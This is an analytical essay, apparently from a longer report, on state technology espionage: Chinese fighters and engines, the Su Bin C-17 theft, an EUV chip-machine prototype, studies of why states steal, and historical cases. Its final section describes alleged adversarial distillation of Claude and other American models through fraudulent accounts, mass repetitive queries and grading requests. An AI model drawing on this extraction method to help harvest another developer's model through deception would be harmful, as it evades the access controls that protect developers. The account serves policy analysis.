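| J-20 engines | Three of four J-20s at a 2018 air show had Russian engines | New J-20s fly with the Chinese WS-10C |
| WS-15 engine | A 2015 explosion that engineers could not explain | Flight tests on the J-20, but no independent data on reliability |
| Carrier fighters | The J-15 could take off with half its fuel or only four missiles | A catapult launches the improved J-15T and the stealthy J-35 |

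China worked around one of these weaknesses, low engine thrust, without fixing it. The J-15 had too little thrust to take off fully loaded from the ramp of an older carrier. The new carrier *Fujian*, which entered service in November 2025, uses an electromagnetic catapult, so its aircraft depend less on their engines for take-off. The J-35 was operating from the *Fujian* about six years after the US Navy declared its own stealth fighter, the F-35C, ready for combat. The J-20 had entered service 12 years after the F-22, so the lag has halved by this measure, though service dates do not measure how well the aircraft perform.

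Commentators often attribute the J-35's resemblance to the F-35 to espionage. Appearance is weak evidence, because designers trying to reduce radar reflections tend towards similar shapes. A stolen specification in a Chinese design file, or a J-35 component that makes sense only in the F-35, would be better evidence, but nothing of this kind is public.

Engines are a better test of Gilli and Gilli's thesis than outward shape, because so much of the skill of making them is tacit. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) describes Chinese institutes working on rotors whose blades and disc form a single piece, which makes an engine lighter. Two institutes reported making such a part from titanium with a laser-based form of 3D printing. The institutes were doing their own research on a known Western technique. Such work is slow, and the WS-10 engine took decades to become dependable.

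Gilli and Gilli wrote that China might catch up, but not at a fraction of the cost and time. Its progress since 2019 is consistent with that claim, because it followed decades of spending and practice. Their more specific forecasts have been less accurate. They quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the gap in engines soon, but China has narrowed it.

Outside estimates put China's J-20 fleet at about 300 in 2025, compared with 187 F-22s built for operational service. The United States and its allies also have more than 1,000 F-35s, but these are spread around the world, while China can concentrate its aircraft near its own coast. 19FortyFive's *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat The F-22* (2026) argues that China is building enough stealth fighters that each one does not have to match its American counterpart. These numbers come from China's factories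 and budget and could not have come from theft.

China may still have misunderstood what it was copying. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis which found that Chinese experts see advanced technology as the basis of American stealth. According to the analysis, American success came from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. An American officer may be inclined to think American methods are hard to copy, but the distinction is sound, because a blueprint does not contain the habits of pilots, planners and maintenance crews.

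### The Su Bin case and the Y-20 transport

Court papers from the prosecution of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with an aviation company in Canada, include an unusually direct statement of what a theft cost. Su worked with two hackers in China between 2008 and 2014. According to the criminal complaint that the FBI filed in Los Angeles in June 2014, he told them which companies and people to target, and picked out the valuable files from lists of what they had stolen. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

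The main target was the Boeing C-17, a large military transport aircraft. The complaint quotes a report in which the conspirators claimed to have taken 630,000 files, about 65 gigabytes, after breaking into Boeing's network in January 2010. The files included flight test documents and drawings of the wings, fuselage and tail, some with measurements and tolerances. The conspirators put their own costs at 2.7 million yuan, or about $400,000, and the C-17's research and development costs at $3.4 billion.

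By those figures, developing the aircraft cost 8,500 times as much as stealing the files. But the $3.4 billion bought a working aircraft and a workforce that knew how to build it, while the $400,000 bought only files. If the files saved China even 1 per cent of the development cost, or $34 million, they saved 85 times what the theft cost, though the aircraft still cost almost as much to develop as it would have without them. The conspirators also had a reason to exaggerate their success, because they were reporting it to people who might pay for more.

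China's large transport, the Y-20, resembles the C-17. It first flew in January 2013 and entered service in 2016. China had approved the project by 2007, so the main decisions about its size and layout probably came before the theft. A high wing, a tall tail and four engines are also common to other transports, including the Russian Il-76, which China already flew. The stolen files could have helped most with details such as wiring and cargo-loading equipment, and with planning flight tests. In that case, the theft would have helped a country that was already close to building a large transport itself.

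The Y-20 went from approval to service in about nine years, and the C-17 took 14. Some of that difference may be due to the theft. But political disputes and budget cuts also delayed the C-17, and Chinese designers could learn from a finished aircraft that anyone could photograph.

Engines most clearly limited what China gained from stealing Boeing's C-17 files. Early Y-20s used engines of an old Russian design that burned more fuel than the C-17's, and the aircraft carried less. Boeing does not make the C-17's engines, so its files could not have revealed how to manufacture them. By 2025, about 15 years after the theft, the Chinese air force was flying the Y-20B, a newer version with Chinese WS-20 engines.

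Su admitted in his plea agreement that he had acted for financial gain, and in one email he complained that a potential Chinese customer was stingy. But he also wrote that stolen data on other American aircraft would help China catch up quickly. The hackers seem to have worked for the Chinese military, so the case meets the definition of technology espionage. The theft could help a government balance the United States even though Su also did it for money.

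### A chip-making machine from hired engineers and used parts

The most advanced computer chips depend on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print patterns on silicon. A laser hits tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with exceptionally smooth mirrors. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it.

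Reuters reported in December 2025 (*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with the technology in 2019.

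The project relied on three sources of knowledge, and only some of what Reuters described was theft:

- **Hired people.** Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and some retired, worked on the machine. Some recruits received large signing bonuses and worked under false names. Hiring an engineer is legal, and so is using general skills learned in an earlier job. Passing on confidential designs is not.
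- **Used parts.** The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Buying an unrestricted part at auction is legal, but using a front company to get round export controls for a state project is espionage.
- **Reverse engineering.** About 100 recent graduates took parts from existing machines to pieces and put them together again, while cameras recorded their work.

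In a separate case that did involve stolen files, a California court ordered the company XTAL in 2019 to pay ASML $845 million after former ASML employees had taken software secrets. The software helps prepare the patterns that chips are printed from, and is not the design of an EUV machine. ASML itself rejected the description of the case as a Chinese national conspiracy.

The Shenzhen project supports Gilli and Gilli's account of what is hard to copy. Its most valuable resource was people who had built such machines before, because they had tacit knowledge that no stolen file contained. The prototype's main weakness was its optical system. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, whose workers have their own tacit knowledge, so hiring from ASML alone was not enough. The project also shows a limit to their argument, since a state that hires a whole team can obtain much more of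 this knowledge than one defector would bring.

China has already used the same mix of methods in chip manufacturing. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, twice sued its Chinese rival SMIC for taking trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million in 2009. It later hired a former TSMC research director, and by 2023 it was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones with older ASML machines that it had bought legally. Soviet engineers had mostly copied finished circuits, whereas SMIC learned to manufacture its customers' designs. That skill stays useful for longer than a copied circuit, although SMIC still depends on foreign machines.

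### Does theft strengthen domestic research?

The East German evidence suggested that stolen information displaced some domestic research. Cheung and his co-authors expect a different relationship in China. They think the capacities to absorb foreign technology and to innovate coexist and overlap, and that a country catching up needs both. Domestic research trains engineers who can understand a stolen design, and they then learn from the design which problems are worth working on next. In the earlier model of lag, only this kind of learning closes the gap permanently.

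The Spey is evidence for the first half of that mechanism, since China gained little from the engine until it had invested in its own workshops and skills. The second half is harder to establish. China's research spending rose rapidly in the same years as its espionage, but foreign investment and education abroad also grew. With these other sources of knowledge, China might have made most of the same progress without stealing. Espionage could even have displaced research in some institutes while helping it in others, and the growth in total spending would hide the loss.

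One indirect test is whether China can produce advanced weapons that have no foreign original to copy. Cheung (2010), in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, expected China to catch up in a few areas by 2020 and thought the defence industry as a whole would need another five to ten years to master radical breakthroughs. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft flew in public view. No country had a crewed fighter of this kind in service, so Chinese engineers had no finished model to copy, although they could have stolen foreign research. The flights do not show that China has caught up with the United States, because the US Air Force had announced in 2020 that it had already flown an experimental aircraft for its next fighter programme.

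## Do states steal because they trail a dominant power?

China's record cannot show why states steal. For decades China has lagged behind the United States in military technology, treated it as a rival and been unable to buy its weapons, and any one of these could explain the thefts. Other countries have had only some of these reasons. For example, an ally may lag behind the United States without fearing it, and a leading power may steal even though it is ahead.

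### Thieves and targets with similar industries

If countries steal what they cannot make, most theft should occur between countries with very different industries. Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom*, tested this on pairs of countries from around the world. For each pair, he compared the complexity of the two countries' products with their government-sponsored attempts to steal economic secrets through computer networks. A product is usually considered complex if few countries can make it and those countries can also make many other things, which is true of jet engines but not of raw cotton.

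Akoto found that two countries are less likely to target each other the more their products differ in complexity. He argues that a government gets more from a secret if its own companies already make something similar, so it spies on countries with comparable industries. The East German results fit this explanation, since sectors closer to the West German level gained more from what the Stasi stole.

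This counts against the simplest version of the claim about motive, that the states furthest behind steal the most. But the states that steal may still trail their targets. The gap between two countries is the same size whichever is ahead, so the result would hold if near followers stole from leaders, leaders stole from near followers, or equals stole from each other. Economic complexity is also different from power. Japan ranked first in the best-known index of complexity for most of the 2000s and 2010s, well ahead of the United States.

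In an article republished by Asia Times, Akoto wrote that a country that depends on imported engines or chips has some reason to steal the know-how, but that overlapping advanced industries are a better predictor of theft. He attributes this to rivalry, mainly between industries. His example is the 2012 hacking of SolarWorld, an American solar panel maker. Chinese companies then used its trade secrets in competing products. China already made more than half of the world's solar panels by then, so it was hardly trailing in that industry.

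Akoto (2021), in *International trade and cyber conflict*, separated trade within an industry, such as cars for cars, from trade between industries, such as oil for computers. State-sponsored cyber attacks were more common between countries that exchanged different kinds of goods, and less common between countries that exchanged similar kinds. This appears to conflict with the later result, because countries with similar industries tend to sell each other similar goods. Both findings could still be right, since the earlier one covers cyber attacks in general, and two countries can have similar industries but trade very little, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

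A state also needs the means to steal. American University's *Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026) summarises another study by Akoto, which examines state-linked cyber incidents between 2000 and 2020. States with low or middling technical capability rarely kept up offensive operations. Highly capable states were much more likely to, and those that started seldom cut back. Akoto attributes this to the high initial cost of setting up dedicated units, which then become a routine part of policy. The study covers offensive operations of all kinds. If the pattern also holds for technology theft, a state may continue stealing after it has caught up because it already has an organisation for doing so.

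### Rivals and export bans

If Resende-Santos is right about threats, theft should be most common where a state feels threatened and the leading power refuses to sell. Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, came close to testing this. They counted cyber espionage incidents by one country against another in each year from 2001 to 2020. Chinese hacking of the United States in 2010 is one observation, and American hacking of China in the same year is another. Their main model has about 711,000 observations, nearly all with no recorded incidents.

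Governments may sanction countries for stealing technology, which would make sanctions look like a cause of theft. To check for this, Yoo and Lee first used past sanctions, voting in the United Nations and dependence on trade to predict which countries would be under export sanctions. They then estimated the number of espionage incidents with a model that included the part of the sanctions the first step had failed to predict. That part had no significant effect, which they took as a sign that hidden causes were not distorting the result. The check relies on assumptions that may not hold, since countries that vote against each other in the United Nations may also spy on each other for the same underlying reasons, with or without sanctions.

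In this kind of model, a coefficient b multiplies the expected number of incidents by e^b. The table gives the main results.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | Expected number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries are strategic rivals | 4.937 | 0.452 | About 139 times as many |
| Thief's cyber capacity, per point on an index | 1.089 | 0.238 | About 3 times as many |
| Target restricts exports to the thief | 0.927 | 0.383 | About 2.5 times as many |
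| Difference in economic complexity, per point | −0.302 | 0.228 | About a quarter fewer, but not significant |

Export sanctions increased the expected number of incidents by 153 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 19 to 435 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Similarity between economies, in the last row, had no significant effect, but this does not clearly contradict Akoto. The estimate has the sign he would expect and is too imprecise to rule out either a large effect or none.

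The figure for rivalry is far too high to take literally. Yoo and Lee took their incidents from the dataset described in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023). It contains 429 incidents between rival states and largely excludes theft between friendly countries, so most friendly pairs appear in the regression as pairs that never steal. Yoo and Lee also ran the model on a European dataset that covers data theft worldwide, including theft without a state sponsor. In that dataset, sanctions roughly doubled the number of incidents, and rival pairs had about 23 times as many as other pairs, so rivalry is evidently important even when the data aren't restricted to rivals.

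But these data count two governments as rivals if they see each other as threatening competitors, regardless of which is stronger. India and Pakistan are rivals, and neither is a dominant power. Yoo and Lee describe espionage as a means of internal balancing, yet none of their variables measures relative power. They offer good evidence that enemies steal from each other and steal more under an embargo, but they cannot tell whether the weaker enemy steals more than the stronger one. They would need to show that to support the claim that states steal because they trail a dominant power.

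The two case studies have the same limitation. North Korea was under sanctions throughout the period, but its cyber espionage was rare until 2012. It increased from 2013, when the United Nations tightened controls on goods with military uses. In the following years, North Korean hackers took plans of the F-15 fighter and documents on South Korean nuclear plants. The timing is consistent with tighter controls leading to more theft, but the United Nations imposed them because of North Korea's nuclear and missile tests. An expanding weapons programme could have produced both the tighter controls and the demand for stolen technology.

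Recorded Chinese espionage against the United States fell sharply in 2016, after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that neither government would support commercial cyber theft. If the decline was real, the agreement reduced how much China stole even though the gap in power between the two countries had hardly changed. Some sceptics think that Chinese hackers merely changed their methods and became harder to detect.

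### The thefts that nobody counts

That doubt applies to every count of espionage, because a dataset can include only the thefts that someone noticed and made public. Yoo and Lee point out that companies often keep quiet about a break-in because they fear for their share price and reputation. *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published in *The Strategist*, reports about 40 known state-sponsored cyber espionage operations between 2014 and 2016 and hundreds since. Theft may have increased that much, or more people may have been looking for it.

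Undetected cases can distort comparisons between states because some countries' thefts are more likely to come to light than others'. Suppose a leading state and a follower each steal 100 designs from the other over ten years. The leader has many private security firms and a government that prosecutes hackers, so its victims disclose 30 of the thefts. The follower's companies have less experience and more reason to avoid embarrassing their government, so they disclose only 3. A researcher would count ten times as many thefts by the follower as by the leader and conclude that trailing states steal far more, even though both stole the same number of designs.

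This bias probably affects the real figures. American firms and officials have published a great deal about Chinese hacking, and Chinese accounts get less attention abroad. At a 2015 conference on economic cyber espionage, Wang Xiaofeng of Fudan University said that China was also a victim and that he expected the threat to grow. His claim and those of American companies may all be self-serving. Skilled intelligence services also leave fewer traces, so if the leading state has the best hackers, its thefts will be missing from the figures most often.

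Historians can partly avoid the problem by using the stealing state's own records, as researchers have done for the Soviet Union and East Germany. Such records usually become available only after decades or after a government collapses.

### French spies and American emigrants

The French state's eighteenth-century archives are a good source on this question. J. R. Harris used them in *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998), a history of how France tried to obtain British industrial methods. Britain led in cotton machinery and in using coal to make iron, steel and glass. From 1719 it banned the recruitment of its skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from mid-century it increasingly restricted the export of tools and machines.

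French officials responded by hiring people who already had the skills. John Holker, a Manchester textile manufacturer, had fled to France after fighting in the failed Jacobite rebellion of 1745. In 1751 the French government sent him back to England in secret to recruit workers and collect samples. He set up a cotton works near Rouen and later became an inspector general of manufactures. In the 1770s the government recruited William Wilkinson, from a leading family of British ironmasters, who helped build a cannon foundry for the French navy and then a large ironworks at Le Creusot.

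Cotton machinery transferred fairly well, but methods that relied on coal did not. Harris stressed that the British workers judged fuel, heat and materials by experience, and that few of them could have written down how they did it. French ironmakers using coke, a fuel made from coal, had disappointing results for decades.

The case partly fits the balancing explanation, since France and Britain fought repeated wars and naval guns were among the French targets. But France had about three times Britain's population and was at least its equal as a great power for much of the century. It trailed in certain industries but not in overall power. French officials also wanted ordinary commercial goods such as velvet, buttons and hardware, which they expected to sell.

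In the 1790s the United States was much weaker than Britain and far behind it in industry. Doron Ben-Atar's *Trade Secrets* (2004) describes how American leaders encouraged people to bring over protected British technology while avoiding open responsibility for it. In 1787 the Philadelphia merchant Tench Coxe paid an agent to obtain models of British textile machines, but British officials seized the models. Three years later Coxe became assistant to Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton. Hamilton's *Report on Manufactures* (1791) recommended rewards for people who introduced foreign machinery. It also noted that manufacturing nations banned the export of their machines and suggested that the United States do the same.

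The most successful transfer did not involve the government. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship of more than six years in an English cotton mill, left England in 1789 despite the ban on emigration by skilled workers and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. He was acting for himself, in search of better pay, so this was not technology espionage. "Stealing Like a State," an *Arena* magazine essay on the history of industrial espionage, nevertheless presents him as part of a recurring pattern in which a dominant power guards its technology and a challenger steals it. The American government's role was to make such private copying welcome and profitable.

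Security played some part in American policy, but the policy is easier to explain as an attempt to develop a poor country's economy. Congress had asked Hamilton how the country could stop depending on foreigners for military supplies, which had run severely short during the War of Independence. However, textile machinery had little to do with matching the Royal Navy, and Hamilton wanted good relations with Britain, whose trade provided much of his government's revenue.

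Arena's earliest example is weaker. It credits England's rise at sea partly to a spy who obtained Martín Cortés's Spanish manual of navigation. But Cortés had published the book in Seville in 1551, so anyone could buy it. The English navigator who brought a copy home had visited Seville in 1558, when England and Spain were allies and the English queen was married to the Spanish king. The lasting rivalry between the two countries came later.

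### Allies and leaders that steal

Theft by allies is harder to reconcile with the claim that states steal because they trail a dominant power. In 1981 France told the United States about its Soviet agent Vetrov, one of the most valuable favours of the Cold War. Around the same time, the French foreign intelligence service was setting up a branch to collect technology and business secrets from companies in allied countries, including the United States. Pierre Marion, who ran the service in 1981–82, later acknowledged this publicly, explaining that France and the United States were allies in politics and defence but competitors in business. According to press reports, French agents had recruited employees of IBM and Texas Instruments and passed information to Bull, a state-owned French computer maker.

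France sometimes responded to American restrictions by openly pursuing independence from the United States instead of stealing technology. In the mid-1960s the US government held up the sale of powerful computers that would have helped French nuclear weapons designers. The French government then launched the Plan Calcul, a public programme to build up a national computer industry.

Israel has also stolen technology from friendly countries for use against its Arab neighbours. France was its main arms supplier until 1967, when President de Gaulle imposed an embargo and held back 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered. Alfred Frauenknecht, an engineer at a Swiss company that made the Mirage's engine under licence, then sold Israel a huge number of technical drawings. Israel was soon producing a near copy of the aircraft, although some accounts attribute this at least as much to secret help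 from the French manufacturer. In 1986 guards at Recon/Optical, an American maker of reconnaissance cameras, caught Israeli air force officers leaving with company documents, and arbitrators later ordered Israel to pay about $3 million. Like Pakistan when it used Dutch centrifuge designs, Israel was balancing against rivals other than the countries it stole from.

Leading states steal too. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar institute, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for the CIA between 1979 and 1985. The US Air Force estimated that his information had saved it about $2 billion in research and development. The United States was ahead in radar and had little wish to copy Soviet sets, so it used the documents to design equipment that would defeat them, just as Soviet engineers used the F-18 documents to plan countermeasures. If the estimate is right, one spy saved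 the United States almost as much as the VPK's entire programme was credited with saving in 1976–80, though the two sides calculated savings differently.

Even a dominant power may be behind in a particular field. Arena describes how the United States, which built more aircraft in 1944 than Japan did in the whole war, lagged behind Britain and Germany in jet engines. Britain gave it a jet engine as part of a wartime transfer of secrets. American teams then took documents and equipment from German laboratories and recruited German engineers, who by Arena's account sped up American aerospace research by at least four years. These seizures differed from ordinary espionage because a victor can take technology openly, but they show that a state far ahead in power will take what it lacks when it has the chance.

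American officials have said that their agencies do not steal designs to benefit American companies. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged in 2000 that the United States had spied on European firms, but said that it was looking for bribery and that most European technology was not worth stealing. If he was right about the technology, leaders may steal fewer designs because they have less to gain, rather than because their motives are better. Followers would then steal more than leaders, as the balancing explanation predicts, even if no follower feared the leader.

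### Trailing states with willing suppliers

A list of famous thefts leaves out trailing states that obtained technology in other ways. Japan after 1868 is a clear example. Western powers had forced unequal treaties on it and were colonising much of Asia, so it had good reason to strengthen itself. The new government sent many of its senior members on a tour of America and Europe from 1871 to 1873. By the mid-1870s it employed about 500 foreign engineers, teachers and officers, and it paid some of them more than its own ministers. It also bought the best ships on the market, and all six battleships it had when it went to war with Russia in 1904 came from British yards. Japan won the war while its own shipyards and steelworks were still learning to build such ships.

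Japan could buy technology because several industrial powers were competing to sell it. If Britain had refused, Germany or France would probably have taken the order. The Soviet Union later found buying much harder because a group of suppliers coordinated their restrictions through CoCom.

In the 1950s China was hostile to the United States, far behind it, and under even tighter Western export controls than the Soviet Union. But its ally, the Soviet Union, supplied equipment and designs for about 150 major industrial projects, sent around 10,000 specialists, and handed over plans for fighters and tanks. China's first domestically built jet fighter, a copy of a Soviet type, flew in 1956. External balancing thus provided the means for internal balancing. This help depended on the alliance, and the Soviet government withdrew its specialists when the two countries split in 1960.

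In the 1940s the Soviet Union bought one foreign technology and stole another, which allows an unusually close comparison. It needed better jet engines, and the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell it 55 of its latest models in 1946 and 1947. Soviet engineers took the engines apart and produced them without a licence. A Soviet version powered the MiG-15 fighter, which surprised American pilots over Korea in 1950. In the same decade Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, which neither Britain nor the United States would have sold. The Soviet Union had the same position in the world when it bought the engines as when it stole the bomb design, but only the engines were for sale.

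| Case | Behind the source? | Hostile to the source? | Main channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain, 1750s–1780s | In some industries | Yes | Secretly recruited workers | Progress in cotton, little in coke ironmaking |
| United States and Britain, 1790s | Yes | Partly | Emigrants and private copying | A growing textile industry |
| Israel and France, late 1960s | Yes | No | Purchases, then stolen drawings after an embargo | A near copy of the Mirage |
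| France and the United States, 1980s | In computers | No | Recruited company employees, alongside legal trade | Bull still made heavy losses |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1979–85 | No | Yes | A spy in a radar institute | Cheaper and better countermeasures |
| Japan and the Western powers, 1868–1905 | Yes | Wary, but with no lasting enemy among its suppliers | Purchases and hired experts | Victory over Russia |
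| China and the Soviet Union, 1950s | Yes | No, both opposed the United States | Aid from an ally | An arms industry that stalled after 1960 |
| Soviet Union and Britain, 1946–47 | In jet engines | Increasingly | Purchased engines, copied without a licence | The MiG-15 |

The number of cases in each category means little because the eight are not a random sample, but a single clear exception can still disprove a strong claim. Japan and 1950s China show that a state can trail a dominant power, feel threatened and build up its strength without relying on theft. France in the 1980s and the United States in the Tolkachev case stole without trailing a power they feared.

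### Balancing or ordinary catching up?

States that trail a dominant power commonly use theft to supplement purchases, aid, hired experts and their own research, but the cases show that it is not their standard response. They rely on theft more when those other channels close. Yoo and Lee's result on sanctions and the Soviet switch to smuggled silicon both support this.

Some writers infer from what a state steals that it wants to balance a dominant power. In *A rising China*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Kihara (2014) argued that China systematically steals from American companies to shift the economic balance of power, and compared the targets with the priorities in China's economic plans. A match between the two is evidence that the state directs the theft. It is weak evidence that China wants to balance the United States, because a government that only wanted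 its people to become richer would also steal what its economic plans called for.

Ordinary economic aims are often enough to explain a theft. Pellegrino, in *The threat of state-sponsored industrial espionage*, notes that Russian law gives the intelligence agencies the task of promoting the country's economic development and scientific progress. He also suggests that slower growth makes theft more tempting for China because it leaves less money for innovation. Neither reason requires a dominant power. Even if all states were friendly, states behind in technology would have something to gain from the leaders' technology, as France had from IBM's.

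Catching up therefore explains more of the cases than balancing does, but balancing helps explain which secrets states pursue hardest and how much they will spend to get them. The Soviet Union sought bomb designs, radar and submarine technology because of the American threat, and no commercial motive could explain those choices. Hostility also leads to theft indirectly, because a dominant power that feels threatened stops selling to its rival, which then has to steal what it might otherwise have bought. The dominant power could probably reduce theft by selling more freely, but it has the most reason to refuse the buyers it would most need to satisfy.

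## What has been taken from AI developers so far

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China, citing national security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company claimed that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain Claude's answers.

American officials and companies have publicly accused Chinese AI developers mostly of adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a rival's model. The best-known trade-secret case concerns designs for computing equipment.

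### The distillation campaigns

The three developers were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. In June 2026 it told American senators and White House officials about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen. Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that this campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not comment.

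*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), combines these figures with evidence on who uses the resulting models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted | Links to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | Documented state use and research |
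| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Indirect |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools | Indirect |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Documented state use and research |

According to Anthropic, the requests differed from those of ordinary customers because huge numbers of them repeated the same pattern and focused on a few skills. Some asked for solutions that another model could imitate. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that the developer could reward its own model for good ones. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its models to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. MiniMax was still training its model when Anthropic detected the campaign. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly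 half its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own, and it used both disclosures to argue for strict controls on chip exports. But other evidence supports the general accusation. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models, and Google reported more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its models.

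There is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, and some of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November 2026. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The dispute is over how much Chinese developers distil American models, whether they use deception to do it, and how much they gain.

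The White House made its first formal accusation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, blaming foreign entities, mostly in China, for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Anthropic told officials that the Alibaba campaign had defied this warning. According to Anthropic's dates, the campaign began on 22 April, a day before the memorandum, though nearly all of it took place afterwards.

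In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new model, Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic released Fable in June and soon switched it off temporarily because of new American export controls, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Developers usually need months to pre-train a model as large as K3, so Fable's answers could at most have contributed to the last stage of its training. Moonshot could have used older versions of Claude much earlier.

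The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* says that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. This would be expected if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, but it is not proof, because the public internet also contains many conversations with Claude, and a model can pick up the name from those.

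The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies named the four developers in the table, along with StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that distillation was the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it.

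Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before some of the listed models came out. Later updates to V3 and R1 may explain why the list includes models from early 2025, but they cannot explain GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not come out until August and September 2025. The agencies may have merged records from different periods.

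The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download and use. Such mistakes make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they do not undermine its main accusation, which company records and Chinese papers also support.

### China's reply and the dispute over the law

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. In October China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research and investment, and said this progress had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'" (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions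 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The Chinese government also accuses the United States of stealing technology. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre claimed that American intelligence had hacked a materials research institute and a large technology company to take trade secrets. The centre published too little evidence for outsiders to confirm the claim.

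Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account, so breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Trade secret theft is harder to establish. American law prohibits obtaining a trade secret by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering. A developer that opens accounts under false names and studies the model's answers has arguably done both. It is also unclear whether an answer can be a trade secret when the company sends it to the customer who asked for it.

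*The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in the legal journal Just Security, calls this a novel question. It says computer-fraud law may fit more directly, because the developers used false credentials to get round access restrictions. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, recommended in 2025 that Congress make it a crime to distil a model in breach of its terms of service. Such a law would be less necessary if existing law clearly covered the practice.

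American developers can also be accused of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion for training Claude on the lyrics of over 20,000 songs. Anthropic contests the claim and argues that its copying was fair use. A court could accept that argument and still condemn the use of fraudulent accounts. But the comparison makes it harder for American officials to persuade other countries that learning from somebody else's output is theft.

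Collecting answers through false accounts is unauthorised, whatever the law calls it. Whether it counts as technology espionage therefore depends on whether the companies acted for the state, which is much less certain.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-known criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

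While still at Google, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from November 2023 that mentioned experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was offering investors his own experience as well as Google's files. He had worked on such systems, so he could also have supplied some tacit knowledge.

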